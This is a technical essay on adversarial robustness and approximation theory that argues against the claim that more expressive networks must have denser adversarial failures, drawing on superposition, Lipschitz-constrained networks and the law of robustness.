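A more recent explanation, superposition, comes closer to Yao's claim. A network can represent more features than it has internal dimensions by giving them directions that partly overlap. This works well if only a few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. Suppose 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1. Raising one of them by 0.05 adds 0.005 to the target's reading, but raising all 100 by that amount adds 0.5.

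Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between adversarial vulnerability and superposition, the packing of more features into a network than it has dimensions. They used small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. When they changed the data so that the networks packed in more features, vulnerability generally increased, though it dropped temporarily when features settled into opposite pairs. When they trained the networks to resist attacks, superposition decreased. In ResNet18, an image classifier, they could test only whether robust training affects superposition, which they had to measure indirectly. The results suggested that more robust versions had less superposition.

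*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) studied a network that had to pass information about $k$ classes through $m$ dimensions. When there were fewer dimensions than classes, the directions representing the classes overlapped, and attacks closely followed the directions predicted from those overlaps. With $m$ fixed, robustness fell steadily as the number of classes grew. With $m = k$, 1,000 attempts at each tested attack size produced no adversarial examples. A linear network with a wider middle layer can compute everything a narrower one can, so in this task extra expressive power removed the failures.

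The results were less clear in image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and measured how well the overlaps predicted the attacks. The correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions before the final layer, but only 0.16 with ten, and attacks still succeeded there. Superposition is therefore enough to cause adversarial examples, but they can have other causes. Packing can also occur even in wide networks. In a model with 384 dimensions, a strong penalty on large weights led the network to use effectively only six, and the correlation rose to 0.79.

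Gorton and Lewis write that if superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, a trade-off is unavoidable, because a robust model would have to give up the extra features that packing allows. This trade-off is between robustness and the number of features at a given width. Extending it to Yao's claim would require showing that larger networks always fill their extra width with even more features. They do pack heavily. Stevinson and colleagues note that the language model Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions for a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens.

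### The Fisher information matrix

Yao's other line of argument is that complex tasks give a network an extremely uneven Fisher information matrix, which then makes its behaviour unstable. Yao's source is *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* (Karakida, Akaho and Amari, 2018). For a network $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, they define the matrix $F$ so that, for a small change $d\theta$,

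$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|f_{\theta+d\theta}(x) - f_\theta(x)\big\|^2 = d\theta^{\mathsf T} F\, d\theta.$$

Both terms of the subtraction use the same input $x$. The matrix measures how the output responds to changes in the weights, whereas an adversarial example changes only the input.

The matrix is indeed very uneven. Its eigenvalues measure sensitivity in different directions of parameter space, and Karakida and colleagues proved that, in layers of width $M$, the largest eigenvalue grows in proportion to $M$ while the average shrinks in proportion to $1/M$. But their theorems apply to untrained networks with random weights and random inputs. *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants* (2019) also derives the "pathological" pattern for random initial weights. Trained networks can show the pattern too, but task complexity cannot be its cause if the pattern is present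 before the network has learned a task.

Yao also writes that the small eigenvalues create instability. Karakida and colleagues conclude the opposite, that the output hardly changes when the parameters move along the corresponding eigenvectors.

A model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, shows that the ratio of the eigenvalues need not reflect sensitivity to the input. Let the input $x$ have mean 0 and variance 1:

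| Model | Largest eigenvalue divided by smallest | Slope with respect to the input |
|---|---|---|
| $ax + 0.001b$, with $a = ½$ | 1,000,000 | ½ |
| $ax + b$, with $a = ½$ | 1 | ½ |
| $ax + b$, with $a = 1{,}000$ | 1 | 1,000 |

The first two models can represent the same straight lines and differ only in the units of $b$. Changing those units changes the ratio by a factor of a million but doesn't affect how the output responds to the input. The third model is 2,000 times as steep, but its ratio is 1.

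Yao concludes that the natural gradient, a training step that multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of $F$, becomes "explosive". The step in $b$ is indeed 1,000 times as large in the first model as in the second. But the first model multiplies $b$ by 0.001, so the output changes by the same amount in both. Besides, a network that has finished training takes no such steps.

There is a genuine link between the two kinds of sensitivity. Let $W$ be the first layer's weight matrix. By the chain rule, for any non-zero input,

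$$\|\nabla_x f\| \;\le\; \frac{\|W\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_W f\|.$$

If a network's output responds little to changes in the first layer's weights, and those weights are not too large, the output also responds little to changes in the input. Yao needs the converse, that high sensitivity to the weights implies high sensitivity to the input. A network whose first-layer weights $W$ are all zero is a counterexample, because its output does not depend on the input but can still respond strongly to a change in $W$.

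## What approximation theory allows and forbids

Even if Yao's three arguments fail, a better argument might reach the same conclusion, but approximation theory limits what it could prove. Networks can approximate any continuous function without being steeper than the function itself, so more expressive power need not bring more sensitivity. The theory does contain trade-offs between accuracy and stability. These arise when someone has to find an approximation from limited data or with few parameters, and they do not rule out stable approximations.

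### Approximating without extra steepness

In 1912 Sergei Bernstein published a formula that turns equally spaced samples of a function into a polynomial. For a continuous function $f$ on the interval from 0 to 1, the Bernstein polynomial of degree $n$ is

$$B_n(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{n} f\Big(\frac{k}{n}\Big)\binom{n}{k}x^k(1-x)^{n-k}.$$

If a coin lands heads with probability $x$ and we toss it $n$ times, $B_n(x)$ is the expected value of $f$ at the fraction of heads. As $n$ grows, that fraction tends to get closer to $x$, so $B_n(x)$ approaches $f(x)$. The error is at most about 1.09 times the most that $f$ can change over a distance of $1/\sqrt n$, as Finch (2004) records in *Moduli of Continuity*.

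The slope of the polynomial is

$$B_n'(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \frac{f\big(\frac{k+1}{n}\big)-f\big(\frac{k}{n}\big)}{1/n}\binom{n-1}{k}x^k(1-x)^{n-1-k}.$$

Each fraction is the average slope of $f$ between two neighbouring samples, so it is at most $L$ in size if $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$. The factors that multiply the fractions are positive and add up to 1, so the slope of $B_n$ is also at most $L$ in size, whatever the degree. For the tent function, the polynomial of degree 100 has an error of about 0.08 and the one of degree 10,000 about 0.008, but neither has a Lipschitz constant above 2.

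ReLU networks can do the same. If we sample $f$ at the ends of $m$ equal pieces of the interval and join the samples with straight lines, a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units can compute the resulting function exactly. Each line's slope is the average slope of $f$ over that piece, so the network's Lipschitz constant is at most $L$, and its error is at most $L/(2m)$. Adding units therefore reduces the error without making the network steeper than the target.

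Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved in 1990 that networks with suitable activation functions can approximate a smooth function and its derivatives at the same time. Gühring, Kutyniok and Petersen worked out in 2019 how many weights deep ReLU networks need for this. Suppose the target has $d$ inputs and $s$ bounded derivatives. Ignoring constants and logarithms, about $\varepsilon^{-d/s}$ weights are enough to match its values to within $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon^{-d/(s-1)}$ are enough to match its slopes too. With $d = s = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 100 weights for the values and 10,000 for both. By these estimates, a network needs more weights to guarantee a well-behaved slope.

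### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit

A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so designers can guarantee a constant of 1 by limiting every layer to 1. In ordinary ReLU networks, this limit also restricts which functions the network can compute. For example, the absolute value has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a ReLU network can compute it as $|x| = \sigma(x) + \sigma(-x)$. But the first layer turns $x$ into the pair $(x, -x)$, which multiplies lengths by $\sqrt2$, and the last layer adds two numbers, which can multiply lengths by $\sqrt2$ again. If we scale both layers down to meet the limit, the network computes only $|x|/2$.

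Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proved in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that no ReLU network with this limit on its layers can compute $|x|$. They replaced ReLU with GroupSort, an activation that sorts small groups of numbers. Sorting never increases distances, and it doesn't shrink slopes the way ReLU does when it sets a number to zero. If the first layer produces $x/\sqrt2$ and $-x/\sqrt2$, sorting gives $-|x|/\sqrt2$ and $|x|/\sqrt2$. The last layer then subtracts the first from the second and divides by $\sqrt2$ to get $|x|$. They also proved that GroupSort networks with suitably limited weights can approximate every function with Lipschitz constant 1 as closely as desired. Multiplying the output by $L$ extends the result to functions with constant $L$.

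Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, proved the same for residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. Their layers use ReLU and have the form

$$x \;\mapsto\; x - \tau\, W^{\mathsf T}\sigma(Wx+b),$$

which has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 when $0 \le \tau \le 2/\|W\|^2$. With $W = (-1, 1)/\sqrt2$, $b = 0$ and $\tau = 2$, this layer turns any two numbers into their maximum and minimum. So ReLU networks can sort too, if designers limit them in a different way.

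Both proofs rely on a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. Suppose a family of functions with Lipschitz constant 1 meets two conditions. The maximum and minimum of any two members are also in the family, and for any two points and any two values no further apart than those points, some member takes those values at those points. Let $f$ be a target with Lipschitz constant 1 on a closed and bounded region.

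1. For any points $x$ and $y$, the family contains a function that agrees with $f$ at both.
2. Keep $x$ fixed. By continuity, the function for each $y$ stays above $f - \varepsilon$ in some neighbourhood of $y$. Finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the region, and the maximum of the corresponding functions is above $f - \varepsilon$ everywhere. It still equals $f$ at $x$.
3. Repeat this for every $x$. Each of the resulting maxima stays below $f + \varepsilon$ near its own $x$, so the minimum of finitely many of them is within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ everywhere.

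Taking maxima and minima never raises the Lipschitz constant above 1, so the final approximation is no steeper than the limit allows.

These theorems imply that a network can approximate the robust classifier of Yang and colleagues. For the CIFAR-10 training images, apart from a few duplicates, a network no steeper than the classifier's distance scores can approximate every score to within 0.1. That network labels each of these images correctly, even when every pixel changes by up to 0.095, about three times the usual attack size.

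The theorems set no limit on the number of units or layers, and Murari and colleagues note that the usual ways of limiting a network's Lipschitz constant noticeably reduce its performance. The theorems also don't establish how steep a function a task requires. Newhouse and colleagues' constrained transformers may have lost accuracy because predicting text requires a steep function, or because the method of limiting and training them was too restrictive.

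### Networks that simple arithmetic can certify

A stable network is more useful if someone can prove that it is stable. Interval arithmetic can do this with little computation by replacing each number in the calculation with a range. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, then $2\sigma(x)$ and $4\sigma(x-\frac12)$ both lie between 0 and 2, so their difference lies between −2 and 2. The tent network applies ReLU to this difference, so interval arithmetic places its output between 0 and 2. This range is correct but wider than necessary, since the output never exceeds 1. The method loses precision because it treats the two terms as independent, although both depend on $x$.

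The same tent has another formula with the same number of units:

$$\tau(x) = \sigma\big(1 - \sigma(1-2x) - \sigma(2x-1)\big)$$

Here interval arithmetic gives the exact range, 0 to 1. The two networks give the same output for every input, but only this one allows a quick proof that the output never exceeds 1.

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved that for any continuous function $f$ on a closed and bounded region and any $\delta > 0$, there is a ReLU network that approximates $f$ and for which interval arithmetic gives the range of $f$ on every box of inputs, to within $\delta$ at each end. They cut $f$ into thin horizontal slices and approximate each slice with a small network whose output, even when computed with interval arithmetic, stays within the slice's height. On any box, at most four slices can lose precision, so thinner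 slices reduce the total loss. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the theorem to many other activation functions.

When Baader and colleagues wrote, the best network certified by such methods on CIFAR-10 classified 49.49 per cent of images correctly and was certified robust on 32.04 per cent to changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. Ordinary classifiers were more than 95 per cent accurate. The theorem implies that if an accurate and robust classifier exists, so does a network that is about as accurate and that interval arithmetic can certify as robust. If nobody finds such a network, either the architecture was too small or the training failed. Baader and colleagues give no training method and leave open how large the network must be.

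### Runge's example and the impossibility theorem

The theorems so far assume that we know the target everywhere and can choose the weights freely. In practice we know the target only at some points, and the method that estimates the rest can be unstable even when the target is stable.

Carl Runge found the classic example in 1901. The function

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1+25x^2}$$

is a smooth hump on the interval from −1 to 1, and its slope never exceeds 3.25. Exactly one polynomial of degree at most $n$ passes through any $n+1$ of its points. If the points are equally spaced, the polynomial begins to swing wildly near the ends of the interval as $n$ grows. Chebyshev points, which are closer together near the ends, avoid the problem. The Bernstein polynomial uses the same equally spaced samples as the first method but does not pass through them all.

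| Degree | Largest error, equally spaced points | Largest error, Chebyshev points | Largest error, Bernstein polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 60 | 0.018 | 0.38 |
| 40 | about 105,000 | 0.00034 | 0.27 |

All three methods choose from the same class of polynomials, so expressive power can't explain the differences. At degree 20, the class contains a polynomial within 0.018 of the target, but the fit through equally spaced points is off by 60 and has slopes above 2,000.

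Errors in the data also affect the methods differently. If every sample is off by at most 0.0001, the fit of degree 20 can change by about 1 with equally spaced points, by less than 0.0003 with Chebyshev points, and by at most 0.0001 with Bernstein's formula. This sensitivity to the samples is different from the Lipschitz constant, which measures how sensitive the finished function is to its input. Bernstein's formula is stable in both senses, but it converges slowly.

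Platte, Trefethen and Kuijlaars (2011), in *Impossibility of Fast Stable Approximation of Analytic Functions from Equispaced Samples*, proved that no method can be both fast and stable here. Their theorem is about analytic functions, which equal a convergent power series near every point. Let $\phi_n$ be any method that turns $n$ equally spaced samples into a function. Its condition number $\kappa_n$ is the largest factor by which it can amplify a tiny change in the samples. Suppose the method converges exponentially, so that for some $\sigma > 1$ and every function $f$ analytic on a fixed region $E$ of the complex plane around the interval,

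$$\max_{-1\le x\le 1}|f(x)-\phi_n(f)(x)| \;\le\; M\sigma^{-n}\max_{z\in E}|f(z)|.$$

Then there is a constant $C > 1$ such that $\kappa_n \ge C^n$ for all large $n$.

The proof uses polynomials that are small at the sample points and large between them. For 40 equally spaced points, one polynomial of degree 20 stays between −1 and 1 at every point but reaches 16.45 elsewhere. For 48 points and degree 24, the peak is 39.28. A method that converges exponentially must reproduce such polynomials to at least half their height once $n$ is large enough, if their degree is a small enough fraction of $n$. Dividing the polynomial by a million brings its samples within a millionth of those of the zero function, but the method must still return a much larger function. It therefore amplifies small changes in the samples by at least half the original polynomial's peak, which grows exponentially with $n$.

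The theorem's one requirement is that $\phi_n$ depend only on the samples, so it applies to polynomials, splines and neural networks alike. Using a more expressive class of functions would neither cause the problem nor solve it.

There are several ways to avoid this trade-off. With $n$ samples, a stable method can still reach an error of about $C^{-\sqrt n}$, for example by fitting a polynomial of degree about $\sqrt n$ that passes near the samples instead of through them. With $C = 2$ and 400 samples, this error is about one in a million. If we can choose where to sample, Chebyshev points allow exponential convergence with little amplification. If we need only a fixed accuracy, some stable methods for equally spaced samples reduce the error exponentially until it reaches a tolerance chosen in advance, which can be close to a computer's rounding error.

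### Choosing parameters stably

Even when the target is fully known, requiring stability can limit how well a given number of parameters can approximate it. *Optimal Stable Nonlinear Approximation* (Cohen, DeVore and colleagues, 2020) describes approximation as two steps. An encoder chooses $n$ parameters for the target, and a decoder turns them into a function, as a network does with its weights. DeVore, Howard and Micchelli proposed in 1989 that both steps be continuous, so that nearly identical targets get nearly identical parameters.

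ReLU networks with $n$ parameters can approximate every function on the interval from 0 to 1 with Lipschitz constant 1 to within an error on the order of $1/n^2$. Cohen and colleagues point out that the error cannot shrink faster than $1/n$ if the encoder (the map from functions to parameters) and the decoder (the map from parameters back to functions) are both continuous.

A theorem of Karol Borsuk explains why, and *Lipschitz widths* (2021) uses it in a similar way. Divide the interval into $n+1$ equal pieces, and on each piece put a small tent with slopes of 1 and −1, which has height $1/(2(n+1))$. Multiply each tent by a number between −1 and 1, with at least one of these numbers equal to 1 or −1. The resulting functions all have Lipschitz constant 1, and together they form a surface with the shape of a sphere in $n+1$ dimensions. Borsuk's theorem guarantees that any continuous map from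 such a sphere to $n$ numbers gives some pair of opposite points the same numbers. (For the same reason, at any moment some two opposite points on the Earth's surface have the same temperature and air pressure.)

The encoder therefore gives some function $f$ and its opposite $-f$ the same parameters, and the decoder returns the same approximation for both. At the peak of some tent, $f$ and $-f$ differ by $1/(n+1)$, so for one of them the error is at least

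$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)}.$$

With 99 parameters, this lower bound on the error is 0.005. Joining 99 equally spaced samples with straight lines is stable and has an error of at most 0.0051, so other stable methods can hardly improve on it. Methods with discontinuous encoders can do much better, for example by storing information in the later digits of each weight. Cohen and colleagues note that, in principle, one parameter is enough for any accuracy if the decoder traces a long curve that passes close to every function in the class. But finding the right parameter value would be practically impossible.

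This is a trade-off between stability and the expressive power available from a fixed number of parameters, but using more parameters makes it possible to have both. Cohen and colleagues prove this for root-mean-square error. If $n$ bits are enough to describe every target in a class to within $\varepsilon$, then $26n$ parameters are enough to approximate each one to within about $3\varepsilon$, using an encoder and a decoder with Lipschitz constants of at most 2.

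Weights can also be unstable when the function itself is gentle. Two units with the activation function $\tanh$ can compute

$$\frac{\tanh((1+h)x) - \tanh(x)}{h},$$

which approaches the smooth function $x\,(1-\tanh^2 x)$ as $h$ shrinks. No network with two such units equals the limit exactly, and coming closer to it this way requires output weights of size $1/h$, which grow without bound. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, proved that networks of a fixed size have such unreachable limits for all the common activation functions they considered, except ReLU and a close variant. (If we measure the average error instead of the worst one, ReLU has them too.) A sequence of networks that approaches the smallest possible error for such a target must have exploding weights. They also proved that two networks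 can compute almost the same function even though no similar sets of weights produce both functions, which may slow training down.

### Stable classifiers that training can miss

Bastounis and colleagues prove that, for certain tasks and any fixed ReLU architecture, every network with that architecture is either inaccurate or unstable once there is enough data, although stable and accurate networks of other sizes exist. The result depends on the network having too few units, so it does not directly support Yao.

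In a simplified version of the construction, each input has two coordinates, and the correct label depends only on the first. The data points have first coordinates 2/3, 2/5, 2/7 and so on, and their labels alternate between 0 and 1. The second coordinate is 0 for points labelled 0 and a tiny positive number $\delta$ for points labelled 1, so a very small network can classify every point correctly by dividing the second coordinate by $\delta$. It will do equally well on new points of the same kind, so ordinary tests will not reveal a problem.

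If we now move every point labelled 1 by $\delta$, so that its second coordinate is also 0, the correct labels stay the same but alternate along a single line. Along any line, the score of a network with two hidden layers of 10 units has at most $11 \times 11 = 121$ linear pieces, so it can cross the cut-off at most 121 times. The labels of the 1,000 points change 999 times, so the network must get at least 439 points wrong. If it classified all the original points correctly, these errors are all among the 500 points that moved. Since $\delta$ can be as small as we like, the network is extremely unstable at nearly all of those 500 points.

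A larger network can produce enough pieces to follow the alternating labels, and Bastounis and colleagues show that it can then be both accurate and stable. The required size grows with the number of data points. The theorem covers every network of the given size, whatever its weights, so the obstacle is the size and not the training procedure. Bastounis and colleagues nevertheless conclude that standard training can't solve the problem because it fixes the architecture in advance. Extra expressive power removes the instability here, much as it can help a network fit noisy data smoothly.

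The regions with different labels also become narrower towards zero, and for 1,000 points the construction guarantees a constant correct label only within about 0.00000006 of each point. The theorem shows that accuracy on test data does not guarantee stability, but few practical tasks are likely to have this structure.

The same points explain why, in their other theorem, no algorithm can reliably compute certain networks that provably exist. A small network fits all the labels if $\delta$ is positive, however small, but no network of that size can if $\delta$ is exactly zero. An algorithm that reads the data to finite precision cannot always tell these cases apart, although they require different answers.

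Even when an architecture is large enough to include a stable network, training may not favour it over an unstable one. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (2023) describes two networks with the same architecture and weights, whose biases differ by an arbitrarily small amount. Neither makes errors on the training or test data. Each outputs 1 inside a cube and 0 outside it, and the second network's cube is slightly larger. Nearly half of the data lie exactly at the corners of the smaller cube. A small random change keeps such a point inside that cube only if every coordinate moves inwards, which has about a one in a million chance with 20 inputs. Almost any tiny change therefore makes the first network err, while the second is stable at all of these points.

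Both networks have zero training error, so training error cannot distinguish between them. A penalty on steepness doesn't help either, because rescaling the scores can satisfy it without changing any label. Testing the points around each training example would reveal the difference, and adversarial training does roughly that. But a thorough check takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs, and it doesn't cover parts of the input space where the data contain no examples.

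## Overparameterised networks: when more parameters bring stability

An overparameterised network can usually fit its training data in many ways, some stable and some fragile. Several theorems establish that a network that fits noisy data closely must be unstable if it has too few parameters but can be stable if it has more, whereas Yao expects instability to grow with the number of parameters. These theorems don't establish that training will find a stable network, and some of the results on that question are discouraging.

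### Average error and the worst nearby input

A model with more parameters than training examples can predict new data well, although statisticians long expected such a model to fit the noise in its training data and predict badly. *The Price of Robustness* (Von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) describes two findings that contradict this expectation. In double descent, a model's error on new data rises as the number of parameters approaches the point where the model can just fit every training example, then falls again as the number grows further. In benign overfitting, a model fits noisy training data perfectly and still predicts new data well.

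Runge's example suggests why the error can peak. A polynomial of degree 20 has 21 coefficients, so only one passes through 21 given points, and it swings wildly if the points are equally spaced. Many polynomials of higher degree pass through the same points, and some of them swing much less.

Both findings are about average error, which can be tiny even when almost every input is close to an error. Suppose the correct label is "no" for every number between 0 and 1, but 100 training examples at random positions have the wrong label "yes". A classifier that answers "yes" only within 0.0000005 of each of these examples fits all the training data and is wrong on 0.01 per cent of inputs. But about 87 per cent of inputs lie within 0.01 of an error, so the failure density with $\delta = 0.01$ is very high even though the overfitting is benign for the error rate.

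### The law of robustness

How steep must a function be to fit noisy data? Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound that depends on the number of parameters. Suppose there are $n$ training examples with $d$ inputs each, and the labels contain noise, so that even the best possible predictor has a mean squared error of $\sigma^2$. A function with a training error of $\sigma^2 - \varepsilon$ has fitted some of that noise. If the function belongs to a class with $p$ parameters, then with high probability

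$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are random, either 1 or −1, and the function has to match them exactly.

1. Take one function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$. In high dimensions, such a function is close to its mean on almost all inputs. The chance that it differs from its mean by 1 or more is at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$, up to constants in the exponent.
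2. The mean is at least 1 away from one of the two labels. About half of the examples have that label, and $f$ has to hit it on all of them. Since the examples are independent, the chance of this is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$.
3. With $N$ candidate functions instead of one, the chance that any of them fits is at most $N e^{-nd/L^2}$.
4. A finite list of functions can approximate every function in a class with $p$ parameters, and the logarithm of its length is roughly $p$. The chance of a fit is therefore tiny unless $L$ is at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

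CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so $nd$ is 153.6 million. If we scale the inputs to length 1 and set the unknown constants and logarithms to 1, the law gives these values:

| Parameters | Smallest possible Lipschitz constant | Largest radius it can guarantee for a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 | 0.018 |
| 1 million | 12 | 0.08 |
| 10 million | 3.9 | 0.26 |
| 153.6 million | 1 | 1 |

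For comparison, two random points on this sphere are about 1.41 apart. Fitting 50,000 labels takes roughly 50,000 parameters, and fitting them smoothly takes about 3,072 times as many.

The theorem depends on three assumptions. First, small changes in the parameters must have limited effects on the function, and the parameters must not be enormous. Second, the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, the concentration property in step 1. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere or cube have this property, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions. Third, the labels must contain noise. Without noise, the class might contain a smooth function that is always right, so a model would not have to be steep.

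Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, weakened the second assumption to allow distributions with heavier tails. The same bound holds for these distributions as long as $p$, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most about 61 times the number of examples. Above that limit, the guaranteed steepness falls faster as $p$ grows, so for some kinds of data a smooth fit may take fewer than $nd$ parameters. Peter also reports a bound by Wu, Huang and Zhang that holds for any distribution of inputs within a bounded region. This bound is of order $n^{1/d}$, which is about 1.004 for CIFAR-10, so it rules out very little.

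The law is close to the best possible. Bubeck and Sellke fit any labels by placing a smooth bump of the right height on each training point. Random points on the sphere are far enough apart that no bump changes the label at another point, so the Lipschitz constant is bounded, and describing the function takes only $n(d+1)$ parameters.

The law's fit to real images is less certain, because photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests. Bubeck and Sellke guess that a robust classifier for ImageNet, a set of 14 million larger photographs, might need 10 to 100 billion parameters, though they call this highly speculative. At the time, networks trained for robustness on ImageNet had 100 million to 1 billion.

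The law supports a trade-off, but one that eases as networks grow, the opposite of what Yao proposes. A small network cannot both fit noisy data closely and have a low Lipschitz constant. One solution is to use more parameters. Another, which Bubeck and Sellke mention, is to stop training before the network starts to fit the noise.

A lower bound that falls as $p$ grows allows for stability but does not guarantee it, since a larger class still contains all the steep functions of the smaller one. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on models with random features, in which training adjusts only the last layer. In their setting, these models stayed unstable regardless of the number of parameters, while a different kind of model became stable once $p$ reached about $nd$.

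The law also concerns the steepest point of a function, and steepness at one point has little to do with how common failures are. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data exactly while its average squared slope is exponentially small. So the law does not show that failures are common, even in small networks.

### Too few kinks force instability

Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved a version of the law that counts kinks instead of parameters. It covers networks with one hidden layer, called two-layer networks because the output counts as a layer, and activations that are continuous and piecewise linear, such as ReLU. The inputs are either Gaussian or spread evenly over a sphere in at least three dimensions. Let $k$ be the number of distinct hyperplanes on which the finished function really has a kink. With high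 probability, every such network that has $k \le n$ and fits the data $\varepsilon$ below the noise level satisfies

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\ge\; c\,\varepsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{(k+1)\,\log\!\big(C(k+1)nd/\varepsilon\big)}}$$

for some constants $c$ and $C$. The width of the network does not appear, and neither does the size of its weights. Idle units and units that cancel each other create no kinks, so padding a network leaves the bound unchanged.

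Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured in 2021 that a two-layer network with $m$ hidden units needs a Lipschitz constant of order $\sqrt{n/m}$, however large its weights. The earlier proof does not cover this, because step 4 needs a finite list of parameter settings, and no finite list can approximate weights of unlimited size. Shmalo lists functions instead of weights. This works because a small Lipschitz constant limits how strong each kink in a function can be, a fact Shmalo calls rigidity.

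To state it, we merge any units that share a hyperplane and drop those whose kinks lie outside the region of interest. The network then has the form

$$f(x) = v\cdot x + c + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\,\sigma(u_j\cdot x - t_j),$$

where each $u_j$ has length 1 and all the hyperplanes are different. The rigidity lemma states that if $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ on a ball, then $|\alpha_j| \le 2L$ for every $j$.

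To prove this, we pick a point on unit $j$'s hyperplane that lies on none of the other hyperplanes. Such a point exists because two different hyperplanes meet in a set of lower dimension or not at all, so the others cannot cover unit $j$'s. Near this point, every other unit is linear. If we cross the hyperplane there at a right angle, the slope changes from some number $\beta$ to $\beta + \alpha_j$. Both slopes lie between $-L$ and $L$, so $|\alpha_j| \le 2L$.

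For example, the tent function can be written with a single hidden layer as $2\sigma(x) - 4\sigma(x-\frac12) + 2\sigma(x-1)$. Its Lipschitz constant is 2, and its largest coefficient has size 4, which is exactly the limit in the lemma. The same idea applies on a sphere, but the lemma needs a correction factor.

Two units with coefficients of a million and minus a million can cancel if they share a hyperplane, and merging removes them. If their hyperplanes differ even slightly, the function is extremely steep in the strip between them. A gentle function with $k$ kinks therefore needs only about $(k+1)d$ numbers of limited size to describe it, whatever the network's weights. Replacing $p$ with $(k+1)d$ in the law of robustness gives $\sqrt{n/(k+1)}$.

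For 50,000 examples with purely random labels, take a network with 499 kinks and another with 49,999. Without the constants and the logarithm, the bounds on their Lipschitz constants are

$$\sqrt{\frac{50{,}000}{500}} = 10 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{50{,}000}{50{,}000}} = 1.$$

With $d = 3{,}072$, the logarithm reduces the bounds to about 2.0 and 0.18, so their absolute values mean little. The bound is still about ten times as high for the network with fewer kinks. That network has only one kink for every 100 examples, so it has to turn sharply at each kink to match so many unrelated labels.

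When there are enough kinks, a gentle fit really exists. Shmalo gives each training point $x_i$ on the unit sphere its own ramp,

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\cdot 4\Big[\sigma\big(x_i\cdot x - \tfrac34\big) - \sigma\big(x_i\cdot x - 1\big)\Big],$$

which is zero except near $x_i$ and reaches the correct label $y_i$ exactly at $x_i$. If no two training points have an inner product larger than 1/8 in size, the ramps do not overlap, and the Lipschitz constant is below 5 for any number of examples. For 50,000 random points in 3,072 dimensions, this condition holds with a probability above 99 per cent. The network has $2n$ units, but the second unit of each pair is always zero on the sphere, so the function has only $n$ kinks there.

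Extra kinks allow a function to fit all the labels without steep slopes, though they do not guarantee a gentle function, as the ten tents show. If kinks were catastrophes, as Yao assumes, the network with one kink per example would be about 100 times worse than the network with 499. An engineer who followed Yao's argument and reduced the number of kinks, while still insisting on a close fit to noisy data, would eventually make the network unstable.

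Trained networks may not take advantage of the extra kinks. Shmalo trained two-layer networks on 192 random labels in 24 dimensions, with a penalty designed to keep the Lipschitz constant low:

| Hidden units | Conjectured minimum, $\sqrt{n/m}$ | Steepest slope found |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2.83 | 5.52 |
| 96 | 1.41 | 4.88 |
| 384 | 0.71 | 4.75 |

From the narrowest network to the widest, the minimum slope allowed by the bound fell by 75 per cent, but the measured slope fell by only 14 per cent. Nobody yet knows whether two-layer networks with far fewer units than examples can reach that minimum, so the gap could arise because training fails to find the lowest slope possible or because the bound is too low.

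The theorem does not extend to deep networks in general. Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with very large weights that fit noisy data with a Lipschitz constant far below the law's lower bound. Rigidity also fails for smooth activations, because two $\tanh$ units with very large opposite weights can add up to a function that changes slowly.

### The average margin of a classifier

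Because rescaling a classifier's score changes its slope but not its labels, von Berg and colleagues work with the average margin, meaning the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a finite set of classifiers on inputs that satisfy isoperimetry, and suppose that even the best of them makes some errors on new data. If a classifier's error rate on the training data is lower than that best rate by $\varepsilon$, then with high probability its average margin is at most of order

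$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal{F}|}{nd}},$$

as long as $\log|\mathcal{F}|$ is at least $n$ and the number of inputs is large. For networks with $p$ parameters, $\log|\mathcal{F}|$ is roughly proportional to $p$, so the largest possible average margin grows like $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$.

This result has more to do with density than Bubeck and Sellke's, because a small average margin affects most inputs. If the average is $S$, at least half of all inputs are within $2S$ of a different label. With the CIFAR-10 values, 50,000 parameters and constants set to 1, $S$ is at most 0.018, so at least half the inputs are within 0.036 of a label change. This is probably the closest proven result to Yao's "dense catastrophes" for a general class of networks, but it applies to small networks that overfit, and the bound loosens as they grow. A label change is also harmless where the correct label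 changes too.

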